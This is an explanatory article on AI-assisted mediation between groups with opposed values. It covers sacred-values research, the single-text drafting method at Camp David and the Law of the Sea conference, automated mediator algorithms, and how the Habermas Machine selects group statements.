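# AI systems drafting agreements between groups with opposed values

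## What does a mediator who drafts do, and why are conflicts over values hard to settle?

A mediator is a third party who helps the sides in a dispute reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. In diplomacy and labor relations, the mediator often writes the agreement, or a first version of it, and changes it as the sides object. AI systems can now do a version of this work. They collect the opinions of people who disagree, write a text meant to be acceptable to all of them, and revise it after criticism. The best known of these systems is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024.

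A hypothetical county has one hospital, and its board needs a written policy on abortion. Some residents believe that abortion ends a human life and that a public hospital should have no part in it. Others believe that the decision belongs to the pregnant woman and that the only hospital for miles must respect it. The board can adopt only one policy, so the mediator's job is to write one text for both groups.

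A mediator can propose an agreement but not impose it. Each group keeps the right to refuse, so the draft has to be acceptable to both. The board could instead hand the question to an arbitrator, who hears both groups and then makes a decision they have promised in advance to obey. It could also hold a vote, in which 51% of the residents can carry a policy against the other 49%.

Mediators call a private meeting with one side a caucus, and people may admit things there that they would not say in front of the other side. Mediators also distinguish impartiality, which means treating the parties evenly in the process, from neutrality, which means having no preference about the outcome. A mediator who privately hopes that the hospital will offer abortions is not neutral, but can still be impartial by giving both groups the same time and taking their objections equally seriously.

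Endorsement also differs from ratification. In experiments with AI drafting, endorsement is a participant's rating of how far they agree with a text, and it binds nobody. Ratification is the approval of a negotiated text by the people or bodies it will bind, as when union members vote on a contract. A person can endorse a sentence and still refuse to ratify a policy built on it.

### The bargaining zone

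A wage dispute is the easy case. Suppose a union will accept a raise of 3.0% but will strike over anything less, and the employer will pay up to 3.4% but would sit out a strike before paying more. Any raise from 3.0% to 3.4% leaves both better off than a strike, and that range is called the bargaining zone, or "zone of possible agreement". The parties may still fail to agree, since each has a reason to hide its limit, but a settlement exists for a mediator to find. If the union's minimum were 3.6%, there would be no zone on wages alone, and the usual remedy would be to add another issue, such as extra vacation days that are worth more to the workers than they cost the employer.

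Peace negotiators hope for the same kind of trade across issues, and a survey can estimate whether room for it exists. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, described eight issues in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, among them settlements, statehood, freedom of movement, holy sites and water. On each issue a deal either kept the status quo or made one specified change, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. In the spring of 2022, 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis each ranked eight of these deals and then placed the status quo in the ranking. From the rankings the researchers estimated how much each population, on average, liked or disliked each change. A deal's value to a population is the sum over the changes it contains:

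$$V = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_8 x_8$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if the deal changes issue $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_k$ is the average value of that change. The status quo scores zero, so a deal lies in the bargaining zone when $V$ is positive for both populations. Of the 256 deals, 55 were in the zone.

That number is more encouraging than most people would have guessed, though it describes averages from before the war that began in October 2023. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. The deal with the largest joint gain also left settlement building and military jurisdiction as they were, so it falls short of what most diplomats mean by peace. More important here, adding up the $\beta$s makes sense only if people will accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another, an assumption that Cavatorta and colleagues state openly.

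### When there may be nothing to trade

The assumption often fails for contested values, which are moral or identity commitments that groups disagree on and resist trading for material gain. The hospital's policy could be written as a number, such as a limit in weeks of pregnancy, which would make it look like the wage dispute on paper. But a resident who believes that abortion kills a person has no acceptable figure comparable to the 3.0% in the wage dispute. A twelve-week limit may be less bad to him than a twenty-week one, but agreeing to either means endorsing what he regards as killing. If the other group's minimum is that the woman decides, no policy meets both groups' minimums. Adding a benefit, like the vacation days in the wage dispute, does not help either, because he may see a new maternity wing offered in exchange for his signature as a bribe.

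Disputes over holy sites are also hard to settle because many scholars consider the sites indivisible. To a worshipper, half a shrine is worth less than half as much as the whole. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, accepts this for most shrines and sacred objects, which have clear boundaries, but denies it for sacred land. Sosis argues that believers see an abstract idea of the land as indivisible, and that this idea may match the physical territory poorly. One example is Gaza, which successive Israeli governments proclaimed eternally united with Israel before Israel handed over its governance in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. The case shows that a government can give up such land, but it is weaker evidence about whether the people who held the land sacred agreed.

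Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for commitments, religious or not, that people refuse to trade at any price. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports laboratory studies in which people responded with moral outrage to proposals to put a money value on such things. A sceptic can reply that outrage is easy to express, and that the same people would give way if the price were high enough. Some laboratory results pointed in that direction, and researchers began to speak of "pseudosacred" values.

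Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They first separated moral absolutists, who ruled out a compromise however great the benefit to their people, from respondents who opposed it but did not rule it out. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees. Each respondent then reacted to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal: a bare compromise, the same compromise with an added material benefit, or the same compromise with a symbolic concession from the adversary. Each survey contained two such experiments, and the table gives one from each.

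| Respondents | Bare compromise, with two states | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
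| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material addition softened opposition among people who merely had a strong preference, but absolutists reported more anger and disgust at the richer deal and more support for violent opposition to it. The addition was sometimes cash, but in one experiment with settlers it was a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war.

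The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among students, and of joy at news of a suicide attack among refugees. Settlers' intense support for a violent response fell by a factor of 0.25. Respondents did not think the symbolic version was more likely to be carried out peacefully, so greater confidence in the deal does not explain the change.

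The design is encouraging for drafters because the symbolic versions shown to settlers and to refugees describe nearly the same bargain, in which Israel gives up the West Bank and Palestinians give up the right of return. Each side minded this two-sided loss less than losing alone. But the study measured anger and support for violence, and an absolutist who is less angry at a deal has not agreed to it, let alone ratified it. Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The fall in settlers' average support for violence had a p-value of about 0.06, though most of the other results would survive a stricter test.

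*Psychology out of the Laboratory*, a later review by Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011), lists replications of the backfire effect among Indonesian madrasa students, among Indian Muslims over Kashmir and Hindus over the Babri Mosque, and among Iranians over their country's nuclear program. The Indian work also tested symbolic trades, which respondents, especially Hindus, accepted more readily than trades with nothing added, according to DNA India's *In a sacred tug of war*. Members of the original team ran at least the Indonesian and Indian studies, so the replications are not fully independent support. In the Iranian study, only eight of the 75 people who answered online held the program sacred. No unconnected group appears to have published a direct repeat of the 2007 design, successful or failed.

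Evidence from Ukraine suggests that whether a refusal to compromise is permanent depends on the issue. In July 2022 a survey experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians found that they rejected political and territorial concessions to Russia whatever the cost in lives or nuclear risk; 79% opposed every option that ended in a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv, as the Blavatnik School of Government reports. The follow-up, *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, put the original experiment and a version with heavier costs to 2,580 people around the end of 2024. Respondents still rejected Russian control categorically, but their resistance to neutrality and to ceding territory had weakened. A mediator would have been wrong to treat every refusal of 2022 as permanent, or to assume that enough suffering would shift them all.

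The way a settlement is presented can matter even when its terms stay fixed. In experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, *Concessions for Concession's Sake* (Assouline and Trager, 2021) found that approval of the same settlement could depend strongly on whether the description made it a negotiating defeat for one side, though the effect did not appear under all conditions. A drafter can therefore use wording to spare a group humiliation or to hide a loss from it, and the two can look much alike.

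### Three things a text can do

When neither side will change its values, a drafter could write a group statement, which is a text expressing what a group can jointly endorse. In the hospital dispute, both sides might endorse the sentence "No woman should end a pregnancy because she cannot afford a child." An AI system or a person can write such a statement, and it may help people who had assumed they shared nothing, but it does not settle what the hospital should do.

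An agreement can also settle what people will do while their values stay opposed. The hospital might excuse any employee who objects and contract with an outside clinic to see the patients. Nobody has to admit to being wrong, and the groups can accept the arrangement for different reasons.

The Palestinian right of return shows both the appeal and the danger of this approach. In 2003 the pollster Khalil Shikaki, later a co-author of the 2007 experiments, surveyed 4,500 refugee families. About 95% insisted that Israel recognize the right as a moral principle, but only 10% said they would use it to move to Israel, according to The Week's *Right of return no big deal*. These results suggest that an agreement could recognize the right while limiting relocation, as one of the symbolic deals in the 2007 refugee survey did. The Washington Institute's *The 'Right of Return' Debate Revisited* (2003)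 disputes this interpretation. Palestinian negotiators had called the right sacred when refusing to limit relocation, so on the Institute's account the word "sacred" signals opposition to any cap. If that is correct, the two sides could agree to the same sentence and expect different things from it.

Finally, a text can bind the parties, which requires terms precise enough for someone to tell when a party has broken them, as well as ratification. Cavatorta and colleagues describe the referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland as crucial to the legitimacy of the peace agreement there. A high average rating from participants in an experiment does not have the force of ratification.

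### The parts of an AI drafter

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole passages by making these predictions one after another, and further training makes it follow instructions. Given fifty residents' opinions and a request for a policy they could all accept, it will write a draft in seconds, and as many alternatives as anyone wants.

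A reward model scores texts. Developers train it on people's ratings or comparisons of texts until it can predict how a person would judge a new one. In a drafting system, it can estimate how much a resident with a given opinion would like each candidate draft, without asking every resident about every draft. The score only predicts endorsement, and it can be wrong about a particular person or a whole group.

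An aggregation rule turns individual ratings or rankings, real or predicted, into one choice. The rule can matter as much as the writing. Suppose one group has 70 residents and the other has 30. Draft A is approved by 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller, or 72 people in total. Draft B is approved by 60% of each group, or 60 people in total. Draft A wins if the rule is to choose the text with the most approvals. Draft B wins under max-min agreement, which scores a text by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Cavatorta and colleagues found the same problem among their 55 deals. The deal with the largest joint gain changed four things about the status quo, while the deals that shared the gains most equally changed only two or three.

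## How does drafting from a single text work?

In single-text drafting, the mediator writes the only draft, collects criticism from every side and revises it until each side can only accept or refuse. Negotiators usually bring their own drafts instead, each asking for more than its writers expect to get, and trade concessions until they meet somewhere in between or give up. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits single-text drafting to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who described it most famously in *Getting to Yes*, the 1981 book he wrote with William Ury.

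### Fisher's procedure

In the hospital dispute, the mediator would start by asking each group about its interests, the reasons behind its demands. One resident demands that the hospital perform no abortions, perhaps because his sister is a nurse there who dreads being ordered to assist. Another demands abortions on site, perhaps because many women in the county have no car. Although the demands contradict each other, an agreement might be able to address both reasons, which may not be everything the two residents care about.

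The mediator then writes a rough draft and shows it to both groups as something nobody, including her, has agreed to. She asks what is wrong with it, without asking anyone to accept it or trade concessions. The method relies on people finding it easier to criticize than to concede. A concession reveals how far a side might go, and the other side will probably ask for the next one. When someone complains that the draft gives patients no way to reach the outside clinic, the mediator learns what to fix without the speaker having to give anything up. In OpenHIE's handout *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, critics explain how and why the current version fails them, and a single drafter or team keeps all drafting authority.

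The mediator keeps revising the draft and taking it back to both groups until she cannot improve it further. She then recommends it and asks each group to accept or reject the whole draft. Neither group commits to anything before then. Each group makes one hard decision instead of dozens, knowing everything it will get in return.

The method owes much of its reputation to one success, the Camp David summit of 1978. Fisher tried to help in many other conflicts, but in *Roger Fisher* (2013), a Harvard Law Review tribute, a former colleague suspected that most of these efforts failed. Camp David is therefore a good example of how the method works, but weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

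### Why it matters who made the proposal

A third party's draft also spares each side from accepting its opponent's. People rate a proposal lower when they learn that the other side made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. In a Cold War experiment, Stillinger, Epelbaum and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it even-handed or favorable to the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

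Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, looked for the same effect among people who live with a conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli plan lower when told it was Palestinian than when told it came from their own government. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", even thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians, apparently because they saw some of their own politicians as the other side.

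Discounting an adversary's proposal can be defended as sensible, since an adversary who offers a term probably expects to gain from it. But the Israelis in the first study were discounting their own government's plan, so that inference was wrong. A third study by Maoz and colleagues explored whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposed them. That would matter to a drafter, because readers may take a phrase like "security arrangements" as a safeguard if one side proposed it and a loophole if the other did.

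Of these experiments, only the nuclear one attributed a proposal to a third party, and those analysts had no stake in the dispute. A mediator's draft may lose the advantage if one side comes to see the mediator as the other side's partner, as one side did within a day at Camp David.

### Camp David, September 1978

President Jimmy Carter invited Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to his retreat in Maryland to negotiate over land that Israel had captured in 1967. The most important pieces were the Sinai peninsula, which Egypt wanted back, and the West Bank and Gaza, where most inhabitants were Palestinians. No Palestinian delegation attended. The best outline of the thirteen days of talks is the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, a US government chronology. According to the office's *Editorial Note*, the official record has large gaps, especially for Carter's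 own meetings, and historians fill many of them from diaries and memoirs.

Carter did not begin with a single text. When Sadat arrived on 5 September, Carter told him that he would hold back any American proposal until Sadat and Begin had explored their differences. Sadat presented an Egyptian paper when the three men met on 6 September. The next morning, Begin complained to Carter that it read like a victor's terms to a defeated country, and wanted Sadat to withdraw it. Carter replied that the paper contained Egypt's maximum demands, so Begin's anger is not clear evidence of reactive devaluation. Two more joint sessions on 7 September went so badly that Sadat saw no reason to continue. The three leaders did not negotiate together again, and Sadat and Begin next visited each other on the evening of the 17th, when the texts were ready.

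Accounts differ on whose idea the American draft was. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Remembering Roger Fisher* (2012) points to Fisher's suggestion to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. In The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*, White House aide William Quandt credits Israel's attorney general, Aharon Barak. In *Camp David Negotiations* (1994), a panel of American participants, including Eilts and Lewis, recalls that the Egyptians had wanted a US proposal since before the summit. These accounts are compatible, since several people can have had the same idea.

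On 8 September Carter told both leaders that a draft was coming. The next day he gave his team a list headed "Necessary Elements of Agreement", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, wrote the *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, which had a preamble and fifteen numbered points, and Vance wrote corrections in the margin.

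The Israelis saw the American draft first, on the afternoon of 10 September. According to minutes from the Israel State Archives (2021), Carter explained that he had used his private meetings with Begin and Sadat to understand how each saw the problem, and had then put his and his advisers' thinking on paper. This matches the first two steps of Fisher's procedure. From 9:30 that night until three in the morning, the Americans went through the Israelis' objections and redrafted some passages. Vance recorded on a master copy which changes the Americans accepted and which they refused. Carter took the revised version to Sadat later that morning, 11 September.

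Showing the draft to Israel first was a mistake, or at least hurt its standing with the Egyptians. That night the Egyptian diplomat Ahmed Maher told Hermann Eilts, the US ambassador to Egypt, that his delegation regarded the draft as "a U.S.-Israeli paper", according to a memorandum that the Center for Israel Education reproduces. The Egyptians knew that the Israelis had seen it first and had spent six hours suggesting changes. Eilts replied that the Americans had turned down many of those suggestions. Maher said that he understood, but that the draft would have been much easier to accept if Egypt had received the original at the start.

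The Egyptians objected to the substance as well. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 12 September records a long list of criticisms, most of them from Osama el-Baz, a senior official in Egypt's foreign ministry. He asked whether the paper was meant as a compromise between the two sides or as a statement of American views. Vance called it a fair and even-handed framework, without directly saying which it was.

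By then the drafting cycle was working less well. In the panel with Eilts and colleagues, Samuel Lewis, the ambassador to Israel, says the Americans wrote a paper, took each side's comments separately, rewrote it and returned it to each side, keeping control of the drafts throughout. Lewis thought the technique excellent, but it had not solved the central problem. Begin believed Israel should never leave the West Bank and Gaza, and Sadat needed some commitment in principle to withdrawal.

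Carter then broke one of Fisher's rules by letting the parties help write the text. He asked each leader for one senior drafter, and on 13 September he worked with Barak and el-Baz for nearly eleven hours over two sessions. Vance continued with them on the 14th. Barak and el-Baz each had to persuade his own leader to accept the result. According to Lewis, Begin accepted wording from Barak that he would never have accepted directly from Carter or Sadat, so the name on a proposal could evidently also help it.

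Meanwhile, the single text had become two. Over lunch on 12 September, the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, suggested separating the West Bank and Gaza from Sinai as a fallback, and Vance told him it would not work. The same day, Carter wrote a separate Sinai agreement by hand in about half an hour. Sadat asked to change the width of a demilitarized zone and the delay before the agreement took effect. Eilts recalls that Begin refused to have both subjects in one document, and that Carter persuaded Sadat to accept two with no legal link between them. Most of the Egyptian delegation fought this because Israel could now carry out the Sinai agreement while the other one stalled, and Egypt's foreign minister resigned before the talks ended.

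The Israelis went through the Sinai draft paragraph by paragraph on the night of the 13th, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting. They debated where to put the word "full", which moved from "full Egyptian sovereignty" to "the full exercise of Egyptian sovereignty" and stayed there in the signed text. The Israeli settlements in Sinai were a harder issue, and the texts left them out because Sadat insisted that they go and Begin would not order it himself. Begin instead promised to put their removal to a free vote in Israel's parliament, in one of the *Letters Accompanying the Documents Agreed to at the Camp David Meeting* (The American Presidency Project, 1978). Sadat and Begin signed both documents on 17 September, after some twenty drafts by Quandt's count on the panel, or twenty-three by The Cairo Review's.

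### One phrase through the drafts

The negotiations were based on Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council passed after the 1967 war. Its preamble refers to the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". Egypt took this to mean that Israel had to give the land back. Begin did not want the phrase in any agreement, and Carter's memoir, excerpted in Time, lists it among their serious differences. The 10 September wording in the table comes from ibiblio's *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, and the final wording from the United Nations' *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978).

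| Draft | What became of the phrase | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September, internal | The preamble quotes it as one of the principles of Resolution 242 | None yet from the parties |
| 10 September, for Israel | The preamble still quotes it, and now adds that states should live "within secure and recognized borders" | Israel wants the phrase out |
| 11 September, for Egypt | The phrase stays in the preamble | Egypt wants it in the operative part, which sets out what the parties must do |
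| 17 September, signed | The phrase is gone, and the agreed basis is Resolution 242 "in all its parts" | Both sides sign |

On 12 September the Egyptians objected in response to an Israeli argument that a preamble does not bind anyone. If that was right, the phrase was of little use to Egypt in the preamble. The Egyptians also noticed that the added words about secure borders do not appear in the resolution's own preamble. Vance answered that the Israelis would "climb up the wall" if the phrase moved, and wondered whether the text could cite the whole preamble instead. Begin spent much of that evening telling Carter why he objected to including the phrase anywhere.

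The final wording is close to Vance's idea. According to minutes from the Israel State Archives, an American told the Israeli delegation that his side had managed to get "inadmissibility" out of the text. The Egyptians could reply that "all its parts" includes the preamble. The signed document also included the full resolution as an annex, so it still contained the words Begin had fought. Both leaders could sign without accepting the other's interpretation or giving up their own.

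The drafters dealt with another sentence by deleting it. Under the draft of 10 September, a new self-governing body in the West Bank and Gaza would draw its authority from Egypt, Israel and, later, Jordan. The Egyptians feared that Israel would use this to claim a privileged position there. Vance asked whether it might be better to drop the sentence, and the Egyptians readily agreed. The signed text contains neither that sentence nor, in its place, the Egyptian principle that authority comes from the people who live there.

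### A lost text and a text for 150 states

In July 2000 President Bill Clinton brought Ehud Barak, then Israel's prime minister, and the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to the same retreat. Clinton's team had spent considerable time on Carter's summit beforehand, but "nobody was really interested in history", as one of his advisers wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. The Americans prepared a draft in the first days, reworked it after Barak objected, and withdrew it when the Palestinians rejected the new version. After that they carried ideas back and forth, largely by word of mouth, with no common document for either side to criticize. The summit ended after two weeks without an agreement. The main reason was probably the difficulty of the issues rather than the loss of the text. Clinton was trying to settle Jerusalem, borders and refugees, and Carter had postponed the hardest parts of all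 three.

The method also worked, up to a point, at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973 to write rules on territorial waters, fishing, navigation and seabed mining for about 150 states. Its 1974 session produced a working paper that set out rival formulas side by side, which gave delegates more reason to defend formulas than to improve them. In 1975 the conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write one text each on their subjects. The result was the Informal Single Negotiating Text, called "informal" because no state had accepted any of it. The conference's officers revised it in 1976, merged its parts in 1977 and kept revising until they had a formal draft convention in 1981.

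Delegates had agreed not to vote until they had exhausted every effort to reach consensus. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, objected to the rules on seabed mining. It failed to get the changes it wanted and asked for a vote. On 30 April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention and four against: Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela. Another 17 abstained, among them Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

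A single refusal prevents an agreement between two parties, but when 150 countries negotiate, the others can go ahead without the one that refused. They cannot make it join, however. In this case, most of the countries able to mine the deep seabed voted no or abstained. The convention came into force only in November 1994, a few months after governments had agreed to rewrite its mining rules.

### The method as an algorithm

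In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), Klein, Faratin and colleagues turned single-text negotiation into a procedure a computer can run. In their model, a contract is a list of clauses, each either included or left out, and the mediator is a program.

1. The mediator proposes a contract at random, as a starting point.
2. It changes one clause, also at random, and shows the new version to both sides.
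3. Each side votes to accept or reject the change.
4. If both accept, the new version replaces the old one. If either rejects it, the old version stands.
5. The mediator repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and the version standing at the end is the agreement.

Neither side has to reveal its reasons, only its votes. This protects secrets, but it leaves out Fisher's first step, and the mediator has to search for a deal without knowing what either side wants. Cavatorta and colleagues could check all 256 of their possible deals, but 100 clauses allow 2¹⁰⁰ contracts (a 31-digit number), which is too many to check.

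The procedure can get stuck even with two clauses. Suppose one possible clause for the hospital policy excuses any employee who objects to abortion, and another pays for patients' transport to an outside clinic. Opponents of abortion value the first at +3 and the second at −1, because they dislike paying for it. Supporters value the transport at +3 and the excuse at −1, because it may slow care. The current policy, with neither clause, scores zero. (The example leaves out residents who refuse to trade.)

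| Policy | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clause | 0 | 0 |
| Excuse only | 3 | −1 |
| Transport only | −1 | 3 |
| Both clauses | 2 | 2 |

Both groups would prefer the last row to the first. But a mediator who changes one clause at a time cannot reach the last row if each group rejects every change that makes it worse off. Supporters veto the excuse, opponents veto the transport, and the hospital keeps its current policy. A human mediator would offer the two clauses together. Finding the right combination is easy with two clauses, but 100 clauses form 4,950 possible pairs, and some bargains need three or more changes at once.

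Klein and colleagues tried letting the sides accept temporary losses. They borrowed the rule from simulated annealing, a search technique in which a program accepts some bad steps early on so that it does not settle too soon. A side accepts a change that costs it $L$ points with probability

$$P = e^{-L/T}$$

where $T$ is its tolerance, which falls as the rounds go by. With $T = 1$, a side accepts a loss of one point 37% of the time and a loss of three points 5% of the time. By the time $T$ has fallen to 0.2, it accepts even the one-point loss less than 1% of the time.

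If both groups in the hospital dispute are tolerant, supporters will eventually allow the excuse clause, which lowers their score to −1. Opponents will then allow the transport clause, which lowers their score from 3 to 2. Removing either clause would now lower one group's score by three points, so the policy tends to stay as it is, with both groups at 2.

But suppose that only the supporters are tolerant. They let the excuse through, and the opponents now have 3 points. The opponents then refuse to add the transport, which would lower their score by 1, or to go back to the current policy, which would lower it by 3. The supporters are left at −1, worse off than if they had rejected everything. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by being stubborn whatever the other does, but both do better when both are tolerant than when both are stubborn. Simulations by Klein and colleagues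 with 100 clauses had the same pattern. Two tolerant sides did well together. When a stubborn side faced a tolerant one, the stubborn side got nearly its best possible contract, and the tolerant side got about half of its own best.

Their remedy was to have each side mark its votes as strong or weak, and to let the mediator sometimes pursue a version that one side has rejected, more often early on than later. This gives each side a reason to call all its votes strong, so the mediator also counts how often it has overruled each side and evens out the numbers.

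Fisher's procedure has a simpler safeguard, because the drafts bind nobody and supporters stuck at −1 can refuse at the end. This protects them from a result worse than no agreement, but a stubborn opponent can still hold them to one that is barely better. Sadat seems to have seen this danger. On 15 September he told Vance that he was reluctant to sign a text with Carter alone because, if Begin did not sign too, it would become the basis for further compromises in any later negotiation. Yet early in the summit he had given Carter three typed pages of possible concessions, and his own delegation thought he was conceding too much. He did get back all of Sinai, the issue on which he was least willing to bend, so it is hard to call him exploited there.

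### The power of the first draft

When both groups in the hospital example are stubborn, at least one of them will veto any change to whichever of the four policies the mediator writes first. The final yes-or-no vote rules out the two policies that leave one group below zero, but either of the other two could pass. In a longer contract, many versions could pass the final vote, some of them much better for one side, and the first draft largely determines which one the parties reach.

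At Camp David the Americans used this power on the question of Israeli settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. Saunders's draft of 9 September would have banned new settlements and the expansion of existing ones during negotiations. The version the Israelis received the next day left the section on settlements blank except for a note that the language would come later. Vance told the Egyptians that the Americans had left it out because they hoped to settle other matters with Israel first. Egypt therefore had to argue for adding a restriction, whereas under Saunders's draft Israel would have had to argue for removing one. The signed agreements do not mention the West Bank settlements, and Carter and Begin later disagreed about how long a freeze Begin had promised in conversation. El-Baz also complained more broadly that the American starting text drew so little on the Egyptian paper.

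Delegates at the Law of the Sea conference worked from the chairmen's text for three years before they tried to limit the chairmen's power to revise it. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, issued a text that departed from a compromise delegates had worked out in informal talks, and the United States protested. The next year the conference decided that nobody could revise the text on his own initiative. A change would have to come out of the negotiations and have widespread and substantial support in the full conference.

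## How do AI systems write a common text, and what have experiments found?

Whoever writes the first draft of an agreement has a lot of influence over the final terms. The Habermas Machine writes many drafts and chooses which to show the group by predicting how each member would rank them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, about 2,500 of whom supplied training data (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

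### One round of the Habermas Machine

The researchers put people into groups of about five and gave each group a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. A round on one question took about fifteen minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
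3. A reward model takes one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rate and rank these, and the Schulze method picks one statement from their real rankings.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
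7. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the chosen statement and the critiques, again by simulated election. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the best first statement and the best revision.

Step 6 resembles Fisher's question about what is wrong with the draft. But Fisher's mediator asks about interests first, revises the draft until she can't improve it further, and needs every side to agree. The Habermas Machine works only from what people volunteer in opinions averaging 65 words. In the experiments it revised once, and a statement could win with a bare majority.

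A language model has one advantage over the computer mediator of Klein and colleagues, which changed one clause at a time and could get stuck. The model rewrites the whole text, so it can add a clause excusing hospital staff and a clause paying for transport at the same time.

The reward model learns from rankings that people gave in earlier sessions. It assigns each statement a score $r$ for each person, and the probability that the person prefers statement A to statement B is

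$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, the model gives a 73% probability that the person will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

### A small election

Suppose five residents discuss the hospital's abortion policy and the system has three candidate texts. Under A, the hospital performs abortions and excuses staff who object. Under B, it performs none but pays for patients' transport to an outside clinic. Under C, it neither performs abortions nor pays for anything connected with them.

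| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 5 | C | B | A |

The Schulze method starts by comparing the statements two at a time.

| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 to 3 | B |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | A |
| B against C | 3 to 2 | B |

B beats both of its rivals, so it wins, although only one resident ranked it first. A count of first choices would have put B last. The Schulze method always elects a statement that beats every other one head to head, if one exists.

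Sometimes none does. Say that in a group of nine, four people rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, which is a circle. The Schulze method now looks at chains of victories and gives each chain the strength of its weakest link. A reaches C by way of B with a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of only 5, so A ranks above C. By the same reasoning A ranks above B, and A wins. (With only five people and three statements, a circle always ends in a tie.)

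Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because it keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. A language model that writes sixteen statements from the same five opinions will produce near-copies. If three residents each favored a different near-copy of one statement and the other two favored a rival, the rival would win a count of first choices.

But a ranking records only the order of people's preferences. Residents 4 and 5 ranked B above A, but they may be content with B, or they may regard both as complicity in killing and B as slightly less bad. The election produces a winner either way, so the experiments also asked people how strongly they endorsed each statement.

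### The 2022 predecessor

Two years earlier, many of the same researchers built a simpler system. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a language model write 16 candidates and a reward model predict each person's agreement, but there was no critique step. Instead of holding an election, the system combined the predicted scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into one number for the group:

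$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{p} + u_2^{p} + \dots + u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the average score. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters. Suppose a divisive statement has predicted scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and a bland one has five scores of 4. The divisive statement ranks first when $\alpha = 0$ because its average is 5 rather than 4, but the bland one ranks first when $\alpha$ is very high because its lowest score is 4 rather than 1.

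In practice, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating in the group. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the statements already reflected both majority and minority views. If all sixteen candidates are written to appeal to everyone, they differ little, and changing the rule for selecting one has little effect.

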